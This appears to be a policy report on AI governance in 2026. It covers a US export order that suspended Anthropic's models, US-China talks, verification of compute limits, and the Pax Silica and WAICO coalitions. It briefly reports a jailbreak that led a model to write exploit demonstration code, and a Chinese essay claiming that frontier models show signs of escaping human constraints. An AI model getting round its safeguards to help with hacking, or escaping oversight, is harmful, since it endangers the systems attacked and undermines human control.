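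Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do well on tests it knew. But the government could publish the threshold that triggers a review, so that AI companies know when to expect one. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption have long stated the strength at which controls begin, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

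On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have a team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor, and to have a board committee oversee both. Crowell & Moring reported that Trump called this "self-policing", and that the text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Outside auditors would improve verification, but the accord has no penalty for a company that never hires one.

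### The order of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reported that several accounts considered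 the order the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading adviser on AI, gave the fullest explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July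 that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak, and that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to all of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI.

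If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model while a Chinese model could do the same thing. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how dangerous the jailbreak was, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. In its first statement, Anthropic described the jailbreak essentially as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which made it sound milder than the second statement did. The government has not published anything that would let outsiders judge the danger. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

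Some people saw the June order as punishment. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

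#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. It normally does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

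Export rules are hard to apply here because Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

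Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access to a model might therefore slowly transfer the technology. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed export rule does not cover the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

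Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyberweapon. That would support controlling dangerous answers, but banning all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter them out. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. The government had also weakened its own position in May 2025 by repealing a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

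#### How access returned

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people cited in a Bloomberg report published by Fortune (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

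Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the tests. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

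Executive Order 14409 had stated that it created no approval process. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, called the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed" and said it involved less process than the voluntary framework. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. Early access remains formally voluntary, but a developer who refuses to give it has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

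The best defence of the letter is that the government may have no time to write a rule if it believes a model can help attackers break into hospitals or power grids, and Congress had given it no better tool. That would justify an emergency order for a few days, but the continuing lack of a standard is harder to defend. Members of both parties raised this at the hearing, and Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process. OpenAI said government control of access should not become the "long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

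The letter was much stronger than the international arrangements. It bound a leading developer, the government had testers who could examine the model, and it had consequences the same evening. But it contained no general rule that other companies could follow, and it could not bind a developer in China.

### What the order meant for allies

The order treated British and Japanese users the same as Russian ones. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the letter covered its foreign staff too. Nothing in the summit declarations, the Council of Europe treaty or the network of institutes obliged the United States to warn its partners, and the letter came without public notice. When access began to return, American organisations regained it first. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international cybersecurity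 partners could regain access to Mythos.

In Europe, the shutdown started or sped up several projects to build AI that Washington could not switch off. It also exposed a limit in the offer Kratsios had made at Delhi. A country can own a data centre built by an American company and keep its data there, but if the model is closed, the company still controls the model and the American government can order the company to withdraw it. Many governments hope to avoid this kind of cut-off by using open-weight models.

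The secret framework may widen the gap. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the framework as a de facto licensing system and asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allied institutes could lose the early access their testing depends on.

By refusing shared rules, Washington leaves decisions about controlling American models to its own officials, who can cut off foreign users without consulting those users' governments or publishing a standard. An international agreement could limit that power, for instance by requiring notice before a government withdraws a model that hospitals or banks abroad rely on. This is probably another reason Washington avoids one, though neither Kratsios nor Trump has cited it.

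## Why have the United States and China not agreed on limits?

Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time and agreed to keep talking and to set up a way of warning each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit what either country builds.

Washington's hostility to global rules only partly explains the lack of an agreement, since Trump is willing to deal with Xi directly. Both governments also have less incentive to accept limits because neither can check whether the other is complying.

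### The racing problem as a small game

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two countries, A and B, each choose between keeping a limit on frontier AI and racing. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B keeps the limit | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B keeps the limit (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing an agreement does not help by itself, because each side still gains by breaking it.

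Inspection can help. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability p before it produces a lead, and both countries then race. A country that cheats gets 1 if it is caught in time and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3p. A country that keeps the limit gets 3, so the agreement holds when p is at least 1/3. Inspectors could therefore miss up to two-thirds of cheating and still deter it, as long as they catch the rest before it produces a lead.

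Suppose both governments believe that an all-out race would probably end in disaster, and value it at −10 instead of 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 14p on average, and the threshold for p falls to 1/14, or about 7%. In general, if a race is worth m to each government, the threshold is 1/(4 − m).

The game has also changed to chicken, because a country that expects its rival to race now does better by holding back (0) than by racing (−10). The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so each wants the other to think he will never swerve. The 1/14 figure assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating will start racing too. That threat may not be believable, because the country would lose 10 points by racing and nothing more by giving way. If the rival expects it to give way, inspection won't deter cheating.

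Even so, beliefs about the danger matter as much as inspection. Greater fear of a race cut the detection rate the agreement needed from 33% to 7%. But both governments have to share the fear. If only one is afraid, the other can race and expect the frightened government to give way. Each therefore has a reason to suspect that the other's warnings are tactics. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leaders and Chinese-backed media called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" to help the United States.

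A real race has more players than this model. Private firms build the AI systems, and a government that intends to keep a limit may not know what its own firms are doing. Other countries could catch up while the two leaders hold back, or could host data centres for companies that want to avoid the limit. Governments can also misjudge how far ahead they are or how great the danger is. The 4 points for racing alone apply only if the winner can control what it builds. If it cannot, racing alone may be worth less than 3, and a government that understood this would keep the limit even without inspectors.

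### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement between the United States and China might bar anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, until outsiders had tested it for dangerous abilities. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, but counting those in China would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

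Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks much the same from outside. A developer could divide one large training run among several sites, or describe it as ordinary commercial work. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the company used the same weights they had tested and had no stronger model on another server. Inspections could also enable espionage, since an inspector with enough access could copy the weights.

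The United States objects to limits because it believes it is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters after the Washington summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not intend to slow down. China has not objected as bluntly, but inspections would probably show Washington how many American chips Chinese firms hold and how they obtained them, which would make it easier to cut off the supply. Both countries' armed forces also use AI, and neither country would want to give foreigners access to those systems.

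Researchers have been looking for ways to check a rival's computing without reading its secrets. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a design in three parts:

1. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later.
2. The developer would keep records of how it had trained those weights. Inspectors could check the records by repeating a small part of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the model and the data stay confidential.
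3. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that states could eventually verify compliance using six largely independent methods: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It also found that many of these technologies still needed to be built or stress-tested.

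Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Four methods that each catch a cheat one time in ten would together catch it about 34% of the time, just over the 1/3 needed in the first version of the game. In the second version, a single method would be enough. But nobody knows the real detection rates, and a state trying to cheat would look for ways to defeat several methods at once.

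China may not trust monitoring features built into chips, because American firms design most of the best ones. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed making exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Both countries might more readily accept monitoring devices they designed together. A limit on computing would also need regular revision, because better training methods make it possible to train equally capable models with less computing.

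### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House statement and the official Chinese summary both made this point. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

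#### Beijing and Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted the Chinese foreign ministry confirming that the two governments would hold talks. The Wire China, citing American media, listed three topics for the May summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

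The first round took place in September alongside trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. This was a change for the American side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in Geneva the Americans had treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing technical risk, while the Chinese saw them more as part of steadying the whole relationship. Putting trade negotiators in charge gets AI more attention from senior leaders, but a quarrel over trade could then stop the AI talks.

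Expectations for the Washington summit were low. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]" (WVIA, *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions*, 2026). At the end of the visit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there had been "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

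Both governments nevertheless published a written outcome. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text contained the same commitments in almost the same words but used the term "AI", although the White House had announced that the two leaders agreed to call the technology super intelligence.

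Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side had explained which incidents would qualify or what it would tell the other. A hotline also depends on both sides answering, and in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

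Bessent gave more detail in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the talks have come to the concerns of people who want rules for frontier AI. But each country could still ignore the other's practices, and neither would get access to the other's models.

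#### Shenzhen

The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not present this as an agreement between the two leaders. They did agree to draw up an "action plan", but for the relationship as a whole.

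The two more striking announcements came the next day, and both were oral. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Trump, back at the White House, said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody explained what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two countries would negotiate them.

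| Meeting | What the leaders are said to have agreed | Who recorded it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | China's foreign ministry, days later |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | Both governments, in writing |
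| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, on television the next day |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters the next day |

Without a text, it is hard to know what the military understanding covers, and Bessent described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing its target, while the second would allow machines to do everything after a general ordered the attack.

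TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. A log can show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer considered the decision first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

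The Lima statement has no inspectors either, but it is much easier to believe because neither government would gain by breaking it and letting software launch its nuclear weapons. Faster military decisions could win battles, though, and Liao said that China's armed forces want AI partly for that reason.

### Chip controls

While the talks went on, Washington tightened its export controls on advanced chips. The best AI chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department added restrictions, including on the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

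The administration is divided over selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips there, KJZZ reported, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but that the Chinese would then "make them themselves". Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s as they tried to build their own supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind.

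China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, which could include resuming China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China had only suspended that ban, and the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American curbs mainly to make China more self-sufficient.

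The controls make an agreement harder because they leave the two countries in unequal positions. If both accepted the same limit now, the United States would keep its lead, and China would have promised not to catch up. This is the strongest part of Beijing's objection to Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development. A government spokesperson called the proposal unfair, WVIA reported. The small game leaves out this inequality because it gives both players the same payoffs. A limit that both could accept might have to let China reach a certain level first, or come with some relief from the controls.

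For Washington, chip export controls are a substitute for an agreement because they slow China down without its consent. Bessent argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American negotiators could also offer to ease the controls in exchange for inspection. But the controls would make a later agreement harder to verify if they led China to make most of its own chips. Governments could track chips from a handful of known suppliers fairly easily, whereas foreign inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factories to count chips made in China.

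### China's rules and its view of the danger

China regulates its AI companies more tightly than the American federal government does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". Companies must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion.

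These rules are binding and the state can enforce them, but their main purpose is to control information inside China. They do not apply to companies that develop models without offering a service to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model, or offer one only to foreigners, without being subject to these rules. Foreign governments also cannot check how China applies them.

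China may adopt further AI rules. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), published by the news site ifeng. These standards could cover training as well as public services. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, has already written a framework with a separate tier for the most advanced systems.

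Chinese official language about the danger has also become stronger. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and it appeared only weeks after Chinese state media had accused Amodei of fearmongering. But it shows American officials that the subject is not taboo in Beijing.

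In public, China asks for shared rules. *王毅：中美有能力发展和管控人工智能* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, said that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called on 23 October for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". It added that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had suggested discussing standards for classifying and grading risks at the November dialogue. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

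China's support for open-source AI is in tension with its call for human control of AI. The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Publishing model weights helps poorer countries and earns China goodwill, but open-weight models are also the hardest to keep "always under human control". So far China has called for human control only in general terms and has not said which models it would decline to publish.

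### Do the two powers already agree on the worst risks?

Some observers think the hardest part of reaching an agreement is nearly done. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion essay first published in Forbes, argues that the major powers are converging on which dangers matter most: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds that they have similar ideas about remedies, including a threshold near 10^26 operations, tests before release, and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

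Chinese and American documents on AI show that specialists in both countries have similar worries, but not that either government would accept obligations to the other. The documents also vary widely in authority. The Chinese ones include the TC260 framework and the work of a research laboratory in Shanghai. The American ones include an executive order that rules out compulsory licensing and a draft law that Congress has not passed.

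The talks are a better test, and they show that the extent of agreement depends on the danger. The two countries agree most firmly on preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals. Bessent said in May that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from such groups, and Xi said in September that they could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Neither country loses anything when the other stops a terrorist. Even on this danger, the September texts refer only to "risks" and name no particular weapon.

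Each government suspects the other of cyberattacks, and both can fear hacking while continuing to do it. Bessent argues that the United States should keep its lead because attackers are already using Chinese models. None of the announcements from the 2026 talks mention mass manipulation. Agreement on it would be difficult because much of what China's rules block as harmful content is political speech that American law protects.

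Loss of control is the least settled of the four risks. The GCSP essay lists it under the heading "The four risks nobody disputes", then calls it the most debated of them. Xi and Qiushi have spoken clearly about it. Trump moved in the same direction with his "too super" remark, two months after he dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy, and that is a real shift if it lasts. Loss of control matters more than the other three risks for a limit on training, because it is the only one that makes winning the race dangerous for the winner.

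Several Chinese specialists would start with smaller steps. In a September 2026 essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. Another proposal, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on AI emergencies, shared terminology and a channel for incidents. It also warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick phone call could prevent that without requiring either side to admit inspectors or give up a model. Neither these proposals nor Bessent's list of subjects for the dialogue includes a cap on training.

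## How have rival alliances taken the place of a common framework?

While Trump and Xi discussed AI, their governments were also recruiting other countries. The United States set up Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which promises its members training, technology and a voice in standards. The older forums got less attention. Tanner and colleagues noted that the G7 leaders left the Hiroshima Process out of their texts at Évian in June 2026, a month after an update to the process's reporting framework.

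Neither new group has a rule on which models a company may train or what tests a model must pass before release. Countries join them mostly to get chips, models and investment.

### Pax Silica

The State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington in December 2025. Eight other countries attended, and all signed the founding declaration except the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. Both have since signed.

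The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and non-binding. In the Lithuanian government's copy, frontier models appear once, in a list of areas for cooperation that also includes minerals, energy and transport. Members agree that it is important to cooperate in keeping sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control" and to respond together to unfair trade practices such as dumping. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from chips to finished applications, but the word "endeavor" leaves Washington free to refuse. The text does not name China, but KBS World saw it as an apparent attempt to keep the country in check, given its dominance in critical minerals.

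India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February, the day before it announced which countries had signed the declaration from its own summit. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who created Pax Silica, presented the partnership there as a way to counter efforts that might constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). The Philippines followed in April, with a 4,000-acre zone for an "AI-native" industrial hub.

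#### The June summit

Pax Silica's membership reached 24 at its second summit, on 25 and 26 June. Tanner and colleagues list ten newcomers: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it wanted more secure silicon supply chains and new opportunities for European business.

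Helberg openly wanted to replace existing forums. He told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to AI, according to the Polish site XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Pax Silica would help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on "digital sovereignty" could, in his view, lead countries to pay for inefficient copies of existing technology.

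At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry. It is the nearest thing the American side has to a common policy on AI rules, and it favours light regulation. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation that lets companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI systems. They also plan joint research, cross-border venture capital and new data centres, and will explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement does not stop anyone from passing a strict law on frontier models, but American officials could quote it against a government that tried.

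The public money for Pax Silica is modest. The US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* offered about $50 million across one to three awards, for projects lasting around two years. The winners would build a platform that certifies where shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that they clear customs faster. Panama's ports would try it first. Kratsios's figure for this year's infrastructure spending by the four largest American AI companies is about 14,000 times the State Department's offer. Any large benefit to members would therefore have to come from private investment. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results so far beyond the Panama pilot, the joint statement and a training initiative with Stanford University. It warned that the coalition would lose its purpose if partners saw no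 clear benefits.

The summit also took place while Anthropic's two most capable models were switched off worldwide under the American export order of 12 June. New members were accepting a promise of access to the full stack in the same week that the United States was withholding part of it from its closest allies. Asked about this by The National, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding", according to *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). That position is consistent, but it means members get access when Washington thinks it safe, and nothing in the December declaration entitles them to a warning before they lose access.

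#### San Francisco

Some members went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Reports give either nine or ten signatories, apparently because some count only America's partners. The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists ten: the United States and the United Kingdom, five Asia-Pacific countries (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign a week later, according to a Financial Times report cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

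The ten governments declared that no country can be secure without protecting its critical technologies, and called this protection a "shared endeavor". They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, safe harbours and supply chain hubs, and "SI security and resilience". The last group could conceivably discuss dangerous models, but the declaration as a whole is about protecting AI from hostile governments and barely mentions the dangers AI poses to people.

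### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, where he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* summarized China's offer as training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted that no G7 or EU country joined. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan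 University, and the total has since reached 38.

WAICO is a treaty-based intergovernmental organisation, which gives it a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the same date for the agreement itself taking effect, though that may be only the decree's date.

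The treaty is about cooperation. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes its aim as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Members could one day use that phrase to justify limits on dangerous models, but the published accounts of the agreement don't suggest that they have to. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

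Members give China political support and, probably, a friendlier market for Chinese technology, and in return they can make requests. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing in November, an Iranian diplomat called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The diplomat also wanted action against military AI, but the organisation will struggle to provide it because its agreement covers only civilian uses.

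| Arrangement | What a member gives | What a member gets | Limit on frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Help in protecting sensitive technology and countering unfair trade | A promise to "endeavor" to provide access | None |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | Support for "pro-growth" rules | Possible joint research, investment and data centres | None |
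| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | A commitment to protect AI supply chains together | A say in the proposed working groups | None among the groups' subjects |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Political support and work on common standards | Training, joint projects and open models | None among its published functions |

Each group also fails the test of coverage because it includes only one of the two leading countries. The groups' duties do not concern frontier models, so it hardly matters whether those duties are binding, and there is nothing for inspectors to check or for a court to punish.

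### Open-weight models as assistance

China can offer poorer countries open-source AI models, which the United States has been less keen to give away. At the Shanghai conference in July, a Chinese official promised to "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

Giving away model weights is unusually cheap foreign aid. A second dam or railway costs about as much as the first, while another copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. The recipient can retrain its copy in a local language, and nobody in Beijing could switch it off the way the Commerce Department switched off Fable 5. After June, that advantage was easy to explain to a health ministry or a bank.

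A ministry that downloads a large model for free still has to buy or rent the chips to run it, and the best chips come from American designers under American export rules. Later models may not be free. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing its models, or Beijing told it to stop, the ministry could keep the old version but would fall behind within a year or so. Engineers who have spent that year building on Chinese models may also find it easier to pay for the next one than to change supplier.

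The United States has also recognized the appeal of open models. Its AI Opportunity Partnership covers "both open and closed-source models", so the two countries differ in emphasis. Releasing frontier models openly makes them harder to control, whichever country does it.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

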